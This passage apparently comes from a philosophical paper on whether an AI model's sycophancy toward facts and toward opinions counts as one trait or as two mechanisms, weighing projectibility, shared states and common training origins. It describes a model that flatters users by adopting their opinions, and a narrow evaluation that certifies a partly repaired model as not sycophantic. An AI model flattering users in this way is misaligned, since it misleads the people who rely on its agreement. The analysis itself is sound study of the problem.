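| Projectibility | Open; may differ by feature | Whether findings about A predict how B behaves |
| A shared variable | Open | Whether A and B feed one selective later state |
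| A common origin | Open | Whether both exist because training rewarded the same effect |
| A real pattern | One trait, or two in a more detailed description | How well each description predicts new conversations |

More evidence could therefore settle much of the disagreement. Experiments can show whether findings about A hold for B, whether there is a shared state, and whether the same ratings produced both mechanisms.

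But suppose researchers settle all this and find that the effects of confidence and expertise carry over from facts to opinions, that the effects of layout do not, that A and B share no later state, and that the same ratings produced both. Two people could accept all these findings and still disagree about whether the model has one trait. Block thinks the old dispute about whether psychology reduces to physics is similar. In his view, once we know which generalisations hold and how different their physical bases are, the rest depends on how we define "reduction".

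Whether to count this as one trait then depends on the purpose of counting. A user deciding whether to trust the model's agreement needs to know only the trait's role, because it doesn't matter to them which mechanism produces the flattery. An engineer who wants to remove the sycophancy has to count the mechanisms, because removing mechanism A would leave mechanism B untouched. A developer deciding whether to change the ratings needs to know the trait's origin.

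Projectibility is the strongest candidate for the general standard, because people who ascribe a trait nearly always expect it to help them predict cases they have not seen. A shared state or a common origin matters largely because it would explain why that expectation is correct. Suppose an evaluator tests a repaired version of the model on false factual claims, finds that it agrees with none of them, and certifies that it is not sycophantic. If the engineer repaired the model by removing A, it will still adopt 60% of its users' opinions.
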